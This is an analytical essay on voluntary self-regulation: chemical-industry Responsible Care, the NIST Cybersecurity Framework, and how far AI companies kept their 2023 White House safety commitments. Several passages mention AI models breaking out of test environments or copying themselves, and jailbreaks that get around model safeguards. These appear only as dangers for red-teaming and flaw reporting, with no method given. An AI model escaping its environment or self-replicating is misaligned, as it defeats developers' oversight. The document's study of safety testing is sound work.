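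Safety was also cheaper to improve than emissions. Managers could prevent some accidents by paying more attention, and workers had good reason to cooperate. Cutting emissions often required redesigning a production process or buying new equipment.

Finger and Gamper-Rabindran think companies needed a code to do something already in their interest because senior managers had been neglecting safety, and Responsible Care drew their attention to it. Chief executives had to sign the yearly reports, and at quarterly regional meetings, those from leading companies put pressure on those whose companies lagged behind. Plants also had to audit their own safety. On this view, a code without penalties can correct an oversight, but it can't get a company to spend a lot of money for other people's benefit.

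Companies' dealings with their distributors fit the same pattern. Nash describes researchers' 1995 interviews with 16 mid-sized members. Some said the code had changed little except their paperwork, while others called it a whole new way of thinking. But all 16 had begun to audit the safety of their chemical carriers, and a handful had dropped distributors that fell short. Here the manufacturers could penalize poor performance by taking their business elsewhere. The distributors' association later made outside audits compulsory and expelled nine companies that refused them.

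### The switch to outside auditors

In 2002 the American association announced that every member would have to hire an independent auditor. Phillips gives several reasons. Performance had leveled off in some areas, and few people outside the industry recognized or supported the program. The law had also come to require most of what the program did. In 1988, 87% of Responsible Care's requirements went beyond regulation, but by 2002 only 25% did.

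Members argued fiercely about the change. Some objected to the cost during a downturn, and others feared that the program would become mostly paperwork. Some also said nobody had shown that management systems improve performance. The association went ahead, and members had until the end of 2007 to complete audits at their headquarters and a sample of their plants. They have to renew the certificate every three years.

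*Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) followed 821 plants from 1996 to 2010. It compared the change in members' emissions after third-party certification began in 2005 with the change at other plants, and found that certification had no statistically significant effect. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) made the same comparison for accidents at 1,136 plants and also found no significant effect.

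The simplest explanation is that auditors judged companies on their procedures rather than their emissions. Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado (2013) explain in *Third Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, an early draft of the emissions study, that a certificate shows that a company has procedures for setting and pursuing environmental goals. It doesn't require emissions to reach any particular level, so a company with modest goals and tidy records could pass.

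But the reform may have done more than these studies could detect. More than 60% of members had already been through the older voluntary reviews, so outside checking wasn't entirely new to them. Members also knew from 2002 that auditors were coming, and any improvements they made before 2005 would fall in the "before" period. In the early draft, the reductions at members' plants seemed to grow in 2009 and 2010, which might mean certification works slowly.

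The draft also left out plants that moved between the two groups, so it couldn't show whether the new rules drove bad performers away. The association had 191 members in 2000 and a little over 120 in 2006. Mergers and the downturn may explain some of that fall, but we would also expect a fall if stricter checking made membership less attractive.

### The industry's case

The industry's own accounts are more favorable. Phillips reported in 2006 that newly certified companies were better organized and had better control over their suppliers. King also became more optimistic. In *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, from the Tuck School of Business, he writes that the industry at first resisted his and Lenox's findings, but then changed the program's leadership, brought in outside verification and designed a way to discipline companies that didn't comply. He also cites his own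 later research, in which members were more likely to have management systems that were reducing their toxic waste. The evaluations of certification, published later, don't support that optimism.

The Canadian association reported that its members cut their total emissions, not counting carbon dioxide, by 63% between 1992 and 1999 while their output grew. Moffet and colleagues attribute part of the cut to compulsory reporting, a separate government program and legal limits on some chemicals. But both association members and outsiders told them that Responsible Care had helped ensure that every company made cuts, not only the leaders. The Canadian program was stricter in some ways. Outside verification began there in 1994, and the association asked one company to leave for not consulting the public.

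Recent American figures are mixed. The American Chemistry Council's *Responsible Care Environmental Performance By The Numbers* (2024) reported that members' emissions of hazardous air pollutants had risen 2% since 2017, while the number of plants reporting them grew 14%. The 2025 edition reported a 6% fall since 2017 and a 14% fall in greenhouse gas emissions relative to output. Neither edition compares members with non-members, so the figures can't show what the program contributed. A change in which plants report can also affect the total more than any change in how they operate.

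### What carries over to AI testing

Responsible Care's record is a reason to be wary of certifying procedures. An auditor could confirm that an AI developer has a safety framework, a testing team and an executive in charge of both, but the developer's models might be no safer as a result. Government testers such as UK AISI and CAISI examine the model itself, which is more like measuring a plant's emissions than inspecting its paperwork.

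The accident study suggests that even a program without penalties might help where a developer has neglected something cheap that is in its own interest, such as securing the environments in which it tests its models. A chief executive who had to sign a yearly report on break-outs from those environments would probably ask more questions about them. Delaying a profitable release because the model might help a stranger build a weapon is more like cutting emissions, where the chemical industry's experience is discouraging.

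King and Lenox suspected that self-regulation needs penalties imposed by well-informed outsiders. They contrasted Responsible Care with the nuclear power industry's program, whose inspectors could report a bad plant to a federal regulator and once got one shut down. Government AI testers have the advantage of being well-informed outsiders, but under a purely voluntary agreement they have no comparable power over a developer that ignores their findings.

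The statistical methods used to study Responsible Care won't transfer easily to AI. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran had 23,780 yearly observations of plants, and their result was still only marginally significant. There are only a handful of frontier AI developers and no comparable public record of their tests, so if an AI testing program failed as Responsible Care did on pollution, researchers might never be able to show it.

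## Who uses the NIST Cybersecurity Framework, and does it improve security?

Companies have fewer obligations under the NIST Cybersecurity Framework than under Responsible Care. They don't join it or pay dues, and nobody can expel them for ignoring it. Many large American organizations say they use it, but there is very little evidence on whether it has made them harder to hack.

### A self-assessment with no pass mark

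In February 2013 President Obama ordered NIST to develop a voluntary framework for protecting critical infrastructure, such as banks, power grids and water systems, from cyberattacks. NIST published the first version a year later. The current version, 2.0, is for organizations of any kind and size.

NIST (2024) sorts cybersecurity work into six functions. An organization sets its policy and decides who is responsible for what (govern), works out what it owns and what could go wrong (identify), puts safeguards in place (protect), watches for attacks (detect), deals with them (respond) and gets its systems running again (recover). Version 2.0 made govern a separate function. The functions divide into 22 categories and then into narrower outcomes, such as keeping an inventory of software. NIST stresses that the outcomes are "not a checklist of actions to perform", and it doesn't prescribe how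 to achieve them.

An organization using the framework can write a *current profile* of the outcomes it already achieves and a *target profile* of the ones it wants, then compare the two and plan how to close the gaps. It can also place itself in one of four *tiers*, from Partial, where it handles risks informally as they come up, to Adaptive, where it keeps improving its defenses as threats change. NIST encourages an organization to move up a tier when its risks or legal duties are greater, or when the benefits would justify the cost.

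Each organization chooses its own target, so reaching it may be weak evidence of good security. Suppose a hospital achieves 40 of 100 outcomes and aims for 45, while a bank achieves 70 and aims for 95. The bank is probably much better protected, even though it is much further from its target.

According to NIST's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the agency doesn't certify use of the framework and has no plans to set up a program for checking it. It also lets organizations decide how to measure whether the framework is working. Private firms sell certificates, and BSI's *NIST Cybersecurity Framework* advertises a service that includes checking the tier a customer has claimed, but companies can use the framework without buying such a service.

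Self-assessment can go wrong even when a company is honest. In comments to NIST on an earlier version of the framework, Carnegie Mellon University warned that small and mid-sized organizations often don't know what questions to ask to tell whether they are carrying out part of it effectively.

### How many organizations use it?

Recent estimates of the framework's use range from under a third of organizations to almost two-thirds, largely because they cover different groups and count different things. The security company Sophos commissioned a survey of 5,000 IT and security leaders in 17 countries, reported in *Is compliance complexity outpacing IT capacity?* Hyperproof, which sells compliance software, surveyed compliance and security staff for *Scaling Smart* (2026). Hyperproof has also reviewed companies' annual filings, as has the accounting firm EY in *Cyber and AI oversight disclosures*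 (2025).

| Source | Organizations covered | What counted as use | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sophos | American organizations in the survey, early 2026 | Saying that they comply with it | 30% |
| Hyperproof, survey | 1,002 responses, late 2025 | Saying that they use it | 48% |
| Hyperproof, filings | More than 2,000 public companies | Mentioning it in an annual filing | 29% |
| EY | 80 of the Fortune 100, mid-2025 | Disclosing that they align with it | 64% |

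None of these definitions requires a company to have done anything in particular. The framework has no required actions, so it isn't clear what complying with it would involve. The samples differ too. Hyperproof's *Top 5 Takeaways from the 2026 IT Risk and Compliance Benchmark Report* (2026) says that close to half of the survey responses came from the technology industry. A company with nobody working on compliance or security would not have been in the survey. The Fortune 100 are the largest companies in the country and have the most money to spend on security.

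The growth rate of uptake is also unclear. Tenable's *NIST Cybersecurity Framework Adoption on the Rise* describes an early survey that put uptake at 29% of organizations, almost the same as Sophos' American figure for 2026. But the two surveys had different questions and respondents, so the match may be a coincidence.

In EY's counts, the share of companies that disclosed alignment with NIST rose from 3% in 2019 to 22% in 2023. It was 47% in EY (2024) and 64% a year later. Much of this increase probably came from companies disclosing more rather than changing what they did. Between the 2023 and 2024 counts, a new Securities and Exchange Commission rule began to require public companies to describe how they manage cybersecurity risks. Other disclosures also rose sharply. The share of companies that mentioned using an independent outside adviser went from 43% in 2023 to 99% in 2025, and it's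 hard to believe that more than half of America's largest companies hired their first security adviser in those two years.

### What happened when the government tried to count

The federal government divides critical infrastructure into 16 sectors, each with one or two agencies responsible for it. In 2018 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, recommended that these agencies find out how many organizations in their sectors had adopted the framework. In 2020 it recommended that they report what had improved as a result. GAO's *Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2022) found that, by November 2021, agencies had determined the level of adoption in only three sectors and identified improvements in only two.

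Even these successes are weak evidence of voluntary uptake. The Pentagon counted defense contracts and found that about 95%, excluding purchases of off-the-shelf products, contained a clause requiring the contractor to follow a different NIST standard, which the Pentagon had matched to the framework's functions. Contractors had to accept the clause to get the work, and its presence doesn't prove that they followed the standard. The Pentagon's inspector general had reported in 2019 that the department wasn't consistently tracking whether contractors did.

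The government's own buildings and agencies make up another sector. A 2017 presidential order made the framework compulsory for federal agencies, so the White House budget office and the Department of Homeland Security could demand reports from them. In May 2018 they rated 71 of 96 agencies as at risk or at high risk, partly because the agencies hadn't adopted parts of the framework. The order was only a year old, so the figure doesn't show that it failed, but organizations can clearly be far from following a framework even when it is compulsory.

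Only the water industry's figure measured voluntary adoption. By the Environmental Protection Agency's count, 146 of the 264 utilities eligible for its free technical assessments (55%) had adopted the framework. The percentage does not cover all American water utilities.

In most other sectors, agencies either didn't try to measure adoption or got too few answers. A survey by the Department of Homeland Security found that 63 of 100 small and mid-sized technology businesses used the framework, alone or with others. Many of these businesses also belonged to other sectors, and the department had hoped to learn about those too, but no other sector had more than 40 respondents out of thousands of businesses. The Energy Department counted 1,940 organizations that had downloaded its security toolkit, but a download doesn't show that anyone used it. The Agriculture Department sent questions to about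 350 representatives and got too few replies to be useful. Reporting use of the framework was voluntary, and Treasury officials told GAO that they couldn't track adoption among banks because they had no authority to make banks answer.

### What pushed organizations to adopt it

Treasury officials also believed that financial companies focus on what their regulators require and would be unlikely to adopt the framework unless they had to. If the officials were right, much of the framework's uptake may be due to pressure from regulators rather than to NIST.

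Some of that pressure comes from customers. NIST notes that some companies require their suppliers or customers to use the framework. A supplier that refuses loses the business, as a defense contractor would. Insurers also often ask applicants about specific defenses, such as whether staff need more than a password to log in. This gives companies a reason to have those defenses, but not necessarily to adopt the rest of the framework.

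Several states instead reward companies with legal protection. Under an Ohio law that took effect in 2018, a company sued by customers after a data breach can defend itself by showing that its written security program reasonably conformed to a recognized framework, such as the NIST framework. The defense covers claims that the company negligently failed to have reasonable security, but not claims for breach of contract. Utah and Connecticut passed similar laws in 2021, though Connecticut's protects companies only from punitive damages.

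These laws make a voluntary framework useful to a company in court, the opposite of what Canadian chemical companies' lawyers had feared. They also reward compliance rather than signing up, because a company has to prove in court that its program conformed to the framework, while the other side's lawyers look for evidence that it didn't. This makes an Ohio court stricter than NIST, which never checks. But the court checks only after a breach and a lawsuit, and a judge has to decide what "reasonably conformed" means for a framework with no pass mark. The defense also matters little to a company that doesn't expect to be sued.

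### Did security improve?

The best before-and-after figures come from the 146 water utilities. At their first assessment, they reported carrying out 38% of the activities that the assessors had drawn from the framework, and after two follow-up assessments they reported 50%. That is an increase of 12 percentage points, or about 32% of the starting level. GAO's summary uses the 32% figure.

We can't credit all of that to the framework. The utilities had volunteered, so they were probably keener to improve than those that hadn't. They also got individual help and an action plan, which might have worked just as well with some other list of good practices. And nobody reported how similar utilities without the help fared over the same period. Still, it seems that a framework combined with expert help can get small organizations to do more. But utilities that counted as adopters were still not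 doing half of what was on the list, so "adopting" a framework can mean very little.

GAO's other example of improvement, the federal government, is weaker. The improvements it lists include a new guide to cyber threats and standards for merging security operations centers. Agencies produced these and they may be useful, but they don't show that attackers found it harder to get in. In the energy industry, 12 of the 57 people who answered questions about their use of the framework reported better basic security practices.

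GAO concluded in 2020 that how much better the 16 sectors were protecting themselves would remain "largely unknown" until agencies reported on improvements. All 12 organizations in the same review that used the framework voluntarily reported benefits, such as identifying risks and sharing common standards, according to HSToday. But organizations that had tried the framework and found it useless would have been less likely to keep using it, and so less likely to be among the 12.

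A larger set of scores comes from state and local governments. *Nationwide Cybersecurity Review Sees Record Participation, Highlights Key Challenges* (Center for Internet Security, 2024) reports that 4,210 of them took part in a free, voluntary assessment, and that returning participants improved by 4% in a year. The assessment scores them against the framework's categories on a scale from 1 to 7 (Center for Internet Security, *Nationwide Cybersecurity Review*, 2025), so a 4% improvement would take an organization from 5.0 to 5.2. Governments that return each year may be the ones that take security most seriously. The scores also measure how well governments think they follow the framework, so they can't show whether following it prevents attacks.

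To show that the framework improves security, someone would need to compare attacks on users and non-users. Counts of recorded attacks could easily mislead, because a company that gets better at detecting attacks will record more of them. For example, a company might suffer ten break-ins a year and notice four, then adopt the framework, suffer eight and notice six. Its security would have improved, but its recorded break-ins would have risen by half. Measuring damage would be better, because a company is less likely to miss serious damage, such as a factory shutdown, than a break-in.

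SANS's *State of ICS/OT Security 2025* (2025), a survey of 330 people in industrial security, reported that regulated sites had about as many incidents as other sites but almost 50% fewer financial and safety impacts. The survey concerned compulsory rules, not the NIST framework. These included rules for the North American power grid and for pipelines, according to Dragos' *SANS State of OT Security 2025*. Regulated sites may have been better at limiting damage, may have noticed more of the small incidents, or may already have had bigger security budgets. The survey can't separate these explanations, but a similar comparison of damage at users and non-users of the NIST framework would be more useful than another count of how many companies mention it.

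### Two schemes with more to check

Britain launched Cyber Essentials, a certification scheme that organizations pass or fail, in 2014, the same year as the NIST framework. To pass, an organization needs five kinds of defense: firewalls, secure settings, prompt software updates, limits on who can use which accounts, and protection against malware. For the basic certificate, an outside assessor marks the organization's answers to a questionnaire. For the higher level, Cyber Essentials Plus, an assessor also tests its systems. The certificate lasts a year, and some government contracts require one.

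The British government reports that organizations with these defenses make 92% fewer insurance claims than those without. This is much closer to a real outcome than anything available for the NIST framework, because an insurance claim means that something went wrong and cost money. Organizations that seek certification are probably more careful anyway, which likely explains part of the gap. Comparing the same organizations' claims before and after certification would help show how much. But even if this explained half of the gap, the scheme would still be preventing a lot of claims.

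Cyber Essentials also asks for much less than the NIST framework. It concentrates on common attacks with well-known defenses, which is probably why an assessor can give a clear yes or no. A certified organization may still be easy for a skilled and determined attacker to breach.

The US Secure by Design pledge covers products, so it is more like a promise to test AI models than the NIST framework is. The federal Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency launched it in May 2024 with 68 software companies. Signatories promised to work toward seven goals within a year, including wider use of multi-factor authentication (a second login step after the password), fewer default passwords, fewer flaws of at least one common type, and a policy that lets the public test their products for flaws. The pledge isn't legally binding. Companies choose how to pursue each goal and how to measure progress,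 and they write their own progress reports.

Some of these promises are easy to check. For example, anyone can see whether a company has published a policy on testing. Other promises depend on data that only the company holds. If one signatory reports how many customers use a second login step and another reports how many of its products offer one, an outsider can't tell which has made more progress.

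The progress reports also can't show what the companies would have done without the pledge. Amazon's cloud computing business, one of the original signatories, began requiring a second login step for its customers' most powerful accounts in 2024, but it had announced that plan in October 2023, seven months before the pledge existed. Amazon later extended the requirement to more accounts, and the pledge may have encouraged that, but it can't have caused the original decision.

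### Defending a company and releasing a model

The NIST framework applies directly to one part of AI safety, the developer's own security. A developer has to stop outsiders from stealing its models and stop the models themselves from breaking out of test environments. Much of this is ordinary security work, and the framework's questions about who has access to each system and who is monitoring it are the right ones.

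The framework's uptake shows that many organizations will say they follow general good practice when they can set their own pace, but not that they would hold back a product because of a test result. A security program is ongoing, so a company can always move one of its targets to next year. Testing a model before release has a deadline, and the company may have to delay the product because of the result.

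Companies also have more reason to follow voluntary security programs than to run voluntary tests for dangerous abilities, because better security mainly protects the company that pays for it. Even so, there is little evidence that these security programs work.

NIST has also published a voluntary framework for managing AI risks, with the same structure of functions, categories and subcategories. EY found that 25% of its 80 companies disclosed in their 2025 filings that they used some kind of AI framework, principles or guidelines, up from 11% a year earlier. Most of these companies use AI rather than build frontier models, and the cybersecurity figures are a reason not to read too much into a rise in disclosures. A frontier developer could truthfully say it uses a framework without having tested a particular model.

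Cyber Essentials is a more promising template for testing AI models, especially the version in which an assessor examines the systems. But its assessors know which defenses to look for because the common attacks are well known. Nobody has a comparable short list of defenses that would make a new frontier model safe, so a certificate for AI models would have to omit some of the most serious dangers or rely on much less established tests.

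Counting adopters should be easier in AI. The Department of Homeland Security had thousands of businesses to survey in each sector, while a government could quickly ask every frontier developer which tests it ran on its latest model. Under a purely voluntary arrangement, though, developers could decline to answer, which would leave the government in the same position as the Treasury with the banks.

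## Did AI companies keep their 2023 promises to the White House?

In 2023 the Biden administration persuaded leading AI companies to make eight public promises, but it created no way to check whether the companies kept them. Researchers later searched the companies' own documents and found evidence that they had done about half of what they promised. The leading developers did much better than the others, but there is little reason to credit the pledge for that.

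### Eight promises and a narrow scope

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI signed first, in July 2023. The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) lists their commitments. They promised to:

1. *red-team* their models, which means attacking them on purpose to find dangerous abilities and weak safeguards, with help from outside experts
2. share information about risks with governments and with one another
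3. protect the weights of unreleased models (the numbers a model learns in training) from hackers and insiders
4. reward outsiders for finding and reporting flaws
5. help people recognize AI-generated audio and images, for example with watermarks
6. publish reports on what their models can and can't do, including the results of safety tests
7. give priority to research on societal risks, such as bias and loss of privacy
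8. build AI that helps with problems such as climate change and cancer

Eight more companies signed in September, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). They were Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI. Apple became the sixteenth signatory in July 2024.

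The first promise is the closest to pre-deployment testing. It lists five dangers that red teams should look for: help with biological, chemical or radiological weapons; help with hacking; harm through the tools and physical systems a model controls; a model's ability to copy itself; and societal harms such as discrimination. But it doesn't set a minimum amount of testing or require a company to delay a release if the results are bad.

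The promises also covered few models. Where they mentioned particular models, they applied only to ones "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", a frontier that then included GPT-4 and Claude 2. CNAS (2023), a Washington think tank, pointed out that this excluded every new system no more capable than GPT-4. A company some way behind the leaders could therefore keep releasing models without having to test them under the promises. It also isn't clear whether "current" meant July 2023 or the day of each release. If it meant the day of release, only a model more powerful than every other model on the market would be covered.

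The White House changed this clause for the September signatories. Its *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023) covers models more powerful than the company's own best model. This made the pledge meaningful for smaller developers, few of which were likely to overtake GPT-4 soon. But the new text also loosened the pledge by requiring red teams to consider each of the five dangers only where it was relevant to the model's abilities and use.

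### What the companies' own documents showed

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang et al., 2025) divided the eight promises into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each based on a passage from the pledge, and scored 16 companies on each, for a total of 480 scores. A company earned a point if its public documents, up to December 31, 2024, showed that it had done what the passage called for. The researchers ignored leaks, press reports and outside analysis, so each company controlled the evidence about itself. For indicators about a particular model, they assessed the company's flagship.

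Two of the researchers scored the companies independently and agreed on 363 of the 480 scores, or 75.6%. Two people answering yes or no at random would agree about half the time, so this is weaker agreement than it sounds. Wang and colleagues blame much of the disagreement on the pledge's ambiguous wording. The whole team then settled the other 117 scores, an average of about seven per company, so small differences between companies mean little. OpenAI came first with 25 of 30 points (83.3%), one point ahead of Anthropic.

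Google scored 76.7%, Microsoft 73.3%, and Amazon and Meta 66.7% each. No other company scored above 53.3%. Apple was last with 13.3%, though it had signed only five months before the cutoff.

The published averages are inconsistent. The overall average is 52% in the summary of the full version, 54% in the summary of the conference version, and 53.3% in the body of both. The average for protecting model weights is 17% in both summaries and 22.9% in both results sections. Most of the discrepancy comes from conflicting scores for Palantir. A table in the full version shows it with all three points for protecting weights, but the text lists it among 11 companies that got none. The company scores listed in the text average about 52.5%, and a zero for Palantir is consistent with the 17% figure, so 52.5% and 17% are probably the better numbers.

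Even the 52.5% average is a little high, because eight companies that didn't make audio or image models automatically got full marks for watermarking. Without those points, the average would be about 49%.

The indicators closest to testing show how far the companies were from a common standard:

| What a company's documents had to show | Companies credited, out of 16 |
|---|---|
| Red-teaming by its own staff | 7 |
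| Red-teaming by outsiders | 8 |
| Red-teaming that covers all the promised dangers | 2 |
| Sharing non-public information with government | 2 |
| Publishing safety evaluations | 5 |
| Publishing the results of adversarial tests | 5 |

Only OpenAI and Anthropic got credit for covering all the dangers. They were also the only two to get credit for sharing non-public information with government, which they received for their testing agreements with the US AI Safety Institute. All 16 companies got a point for joining a forum on safety standards because they belonged to the institute's consortium.

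Two companies got the point for coverage under a strict rule that gave a company that tested for four of the five dangers the same zero as one that tested for none. Google lost the point because its technical report didn't cover tool use. Anthropic got the point, even though the explanation for its score mentions national security, weapons, and trust and safety but not tool use. A slightly different reading of the documents could have changed the count to one or three.

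The scores for outside red-teaming are also hard to compare. Cohere got the point for taking part in a public red-teaming contest. IBM hired another company to red-team its Granite models but didn't get the point because IBM didn't explain how the work was done. Many people would consider IBM's arrangement closer to what the White House asked for.

### Why the leading developers scored higher

The six highest-scoring companies were the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for developers of advanced models. They averaged 74.4%, compared with 40.7% for the other ten. Companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69.0%, while those that signed that September averaged 44.6%.

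The gap between forum members and other companies is largely the same as the gap between early and later signatories, because six of the seven July signatories belonged to the forum. The seventh, Inflection, scored 36.7%, below the September average, so the advantage of signing early disappears without the forum's members. These gaps don't establish that joining the forum or signing early made companies more careful.

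Part of the forum members' lead also comes from the scoring. Two of the 30 indicators concern sharing information with other companies and belonging to a forum that shares information about risks. Members got both points for being members, and few other companies got either. These two indicators account for about 5 of the 34 percentage points between the groups.

Much of the rest is probably a selection effect. The forum's members build some of the most capable models and get the most attention from journalists and governments, so they had more reason than the others to publish detailed safety documents even without a pledge. Some of the September signatories hardly develop models, so promises about model weights and red-teaming fit them poorly. Wang and colleagues suspect that the July group did better because its business practices already fitted the commitments better. They don't think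 its two extra months explain the lead, since both groups had more than 15 months to publish something.

The forum may have helped somewhat, because it published technical reports meant partly to help companies keep voluntary commitments, and members could learn from one another. But measuring its effect would require scores from before July 2023, when Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded it, and scores for similar companies that never joined, and nobody has either. The effect of the pledge itself is also hard to measure, because all 16 companies in the study had signed it, leaving no non-signers to compare them with.

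### Does silence mean a broken promise?

A zero in this study means the researchers didn't find enough public evidence, so the company may still have done the work. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this, and note that security concerns or contracts with other organizations may prevent a company from publishing what it does. They still think it is fair to judge companies by their disclosures, because the promises were public and companies could probably reveal more without harming themselves.

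The objection is most convincing for the promise to protect model weights, where 11 companies scored zero. A detailed account of a company's defenses could help an attacker, and a company has good reason to protect a model that may have been very expensive to train. Some of this work was private. GovAI's *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context* reports that, according to a White House adviser, the government had already given leading labs briefings on cybersecurity. The 17% average is therefore poor evidence that companies left their models unprotected, but it does show that the public had no way to tell whether they had.

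The objection is much weaker where a company promised to publish something. The sixth commitment requires public reports on safety evaluations and adversarial tests. In the first commitment, companies also agreed to disclose their red-teaming and safety procedures, though Wang and colleagues treat the sixth as the only promise of disclosure. A company that released a model covered by the pledge and published none of this information broke the pledge.

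Eleven of the 16 companies got no credit for publishing safety evaluations. Two of them, Cohere and IBM, had published results but lost the point because they left out severe dangers such as biological and chemical weapons. The pledge does ask for results on dangerous abilities, but only as far as a company can responsibly disclose them. It also covers only models more powerful than the frontier, and a company's flagship model may not be, so some companies may not have had to publish a report at all. This scope limit is both a defense for the companies and a weakness of the pledge, because it makes it hard to prove that any company broke its promise.

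In July 2024, Melissa Heikkilä of *MIT Technology Review* asked the seven original signatories what they had done about each commitment, and all except Inflection replied. According to Wang and colleagues' summary, the article found evidence of red-teaming, watermarking and investment in safety research, but less evidence of sharing information, rewarding outsiders for reporting flaws, and public reporting. The companies could have described private work in their replies, so this suggests that the gaps weren't only due to the limits of what researchers could find online. But the replies were brief, and nobody checked them.

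A yes-or-no score can also give a company too much credit, because it can show that the company tested a model but not that it took the results seriously. OpenAI scored 100% on red-teaming, yet Transformer's July 2024 article *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House* cites a *Washington Post* report that OpenAI had rushed its internal testing of GPT-4o into a single week. One insider told the *Post* that staff had planned the launch party before they knew whether the model was safe to release.

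Transformer also reported that Microsoft and Meta didn't appear to test whether their models could copy themselves, one of the dangers named in the pledge. Meta replied that it did test for autonomous hacking abilities, which might be an early sign of the same danger. It's hard to say whether that was enough, because the companies pledged only to give "significant attention" to self-replication, without specifying a test.

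### A promise that outsiders could test

The fourth commitment, on reporting flaws, is the best one for distinguishing what companies did from what they published. A reward for reporting flaws has to be public to attract reports, and anyone can message a company to see whether it replies.

The 16 companies averaged 34.4% on the pledge to reward people who report flaws in AI systems, and eight scored zero. This scoring is probably too harsh. A company could keep the pledge either by setting up bounties, contests or prizes, or by including its AI systems in an existing bug bounty program, which pays for reports of software flaws. Wang and colleagues made these two separate indicators, so Google got only half marks for extending its existing program to attacks on generative AI. If either option was enough, eight of the 16 companies (50%) kept the pledge.

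However, some of those eight excluded the flaws that matter most for safety. Zach Stein-Perlman, an independent researcher, told Transformer in 2024 that the bounty programs of Google, Microsoft and Meta left out *jailbreaks*, which are ways of getting around a model's safeguards. He thought the programs arguably complied because the commitment was so vaguely worded. He also said that OpenAI's program excluded problems with its models. OpenAI had full marks for this commitment by the end of the year, so it may have widened its program, or the two assessments may have used different standards.

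In February 2024, Jones's *How are AI companies doing with their voluntary commitments on vulnerability reporting?* tested the reporting process at each company that had signed by then. It also covered similar British commitments. Jones reviewed the published procedures, sent in test reports, and scored each company out of 20. Google and Nvidia scored 20, Microsoft 18, OpenAI 12, Amazon 6 and Stability AI 1. A company could have scored 17, enough to finish in the top five, just by listing an email address and answering the messages sent to it.

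The companies knew how to receive messages, since Jones found every company's press contact within minutes. They accommodated journalists more readily than people reporting safety flaws, presumably because they valued publicity more. They also handled ordinary cybersecurity flaws much better than flaws in their models, perhaps because they had been doing it for longer.

The two studies rank some companies very differently. Jones gave Nvidia a perfect score, while Wang and colleagues, who found no bounty covering its AI systems, gave it zero. OpenAI did much better with Wang and colleagues than with Jones. The studies were ten months apart and measured different things. A researcher with a dangerous flaw to report might prefer a company that answers its email to one whose bounty program has many exclusions, but the White House had asked companies to offer rewards.

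Later evidence suggests that the problem persisted. Stanford CRFM's *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (2025) describes researchers who didn't report flaws because they lacked legal protection, or who told only one developer about a flaw that affected several. In *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors*, Piao (2025) compared companies' policies with 1,130 AI incidents and 359 academic publications and found that bug bounty policies had lagged behind both. In August 2026, three years after the pledge, Barton-Cooper and Gleave wrote in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that researchers still had no safe and reliable way to tell companies about jailbreaks. They also say that companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they know about it, so better reporting would be an easy improvement.

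### Did the pledge change what companies did?

Even a perfect score wouldn't show that the pledge had an effect. In *Biden makes new deal with leading AI companies*, the law firm Slaughter and May noted that the signatories would already be red-teaming their models before release. The firm also doubted that the pledge would make companies publish more than they were comfortable with, since several already published some information and held back the rest.

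The scores can't show whether the promises changed what companies did, because Wang and colleagues looked for actions companies had taken since the beginning of 2023. A company could earn a point for something it did months before it signed. All 16 companies got the point for reporting what their models can do, but a company that wants to sell a model will describe its abilities anyway.

The pledge's effect should be easiest to detect in promises that required something new and brought little commercial benefit. One was red-teaming for every listed danger, for which only two companies got credit. Another was bug bounties for AI. Google extended its program to generative AI in 2023, and Anthropic later started a bounty for universal jailbreaks, which work on many kinds of request. The pledge may have encouraged both, but the British government was asking for similar things, and customers and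 researchers were pressing companies to find jailbreaks before criminals did.

Overlapping pledges make it even harder to tell why a company acted. Anthropic has a web page that matches each of its voluntary commitments with what it has done. The same risk assessments count toward the White House pledge, an international code from the G7, and the commitments companies made at a 2024 summit in Seoul. Wang and colleagues praise the page because it lets outsiders see how Anthropic interprets its promises, but it can't show which of those promises, if any, led Anthropic to do the assessments.

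The researchers make three recommendations for future pledges:

- **Be precise.** A commitment should state a specific goal and the evidence that would show a company had reached it. Nobody can say when a company has done enough to "protect children", for example. Meta got a point for working with child protection groups, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.
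- **Fit the commitment to the company.** A business that doesn't develop models shouldn't have to promise to secure their weights. A separate White House pledge in 2024, on sexual images made or shared without consent, gave Meta and Microsoft different duties for their different products.
- **Let the public check.** Companies could publish a report six months after signing that explains what they did about each commitment, and what they would have done without it.

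The third recommendation would do the most to reveal an effect, but companies have good reason to credit the pledge with work they had already planned, because doing so pleases the government and requires no extra work. A report written before signing that lists the tests a company already ran would be harder to manipulate. Standard reports would at least make disputed claims easier to spot. Salesforce, for instance, said its bug bounty program met the commitment on flaw reporting, but it didn't specify that the program covered its own AI systems.

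### What became of the pledge after 2025

When the companies signed, they had reason to expect that rules would follow. The White House called the promises a bridge to government action and said it was preparing an executive order and would pursue legislation. President Biden signed the order that October, and President Trump rescinded it when he returned to office in January 2025.

Wang and colleagues point out that nobody formally cancelled the pledge. It has no fixed end date, and the companies said they intended to keep it until regulations covering "substantially the same issues" came into force. The text doesn't specify whose regulations count. California and the European Union have since adopted rules on some of the same subjects, so a company could argue that part of its promise has expired. The White House's page about the pledge is now archived and labeled as historical material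 "frozen in time".

Wang and colleagues collected evidence only up to December 31, 2024, three weeks before Biden left office, so they couldn't use the change of government to test whether companies kept their promises out of fear of a law or out of professional habit. They published all 480 scores with their reasons for each, so someone could repeat the scoring with newer documents. That person would have to separate what companies did because of the pledge from what the newer laws required.

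## Do companies follow the safety frameworks they write for themselves?

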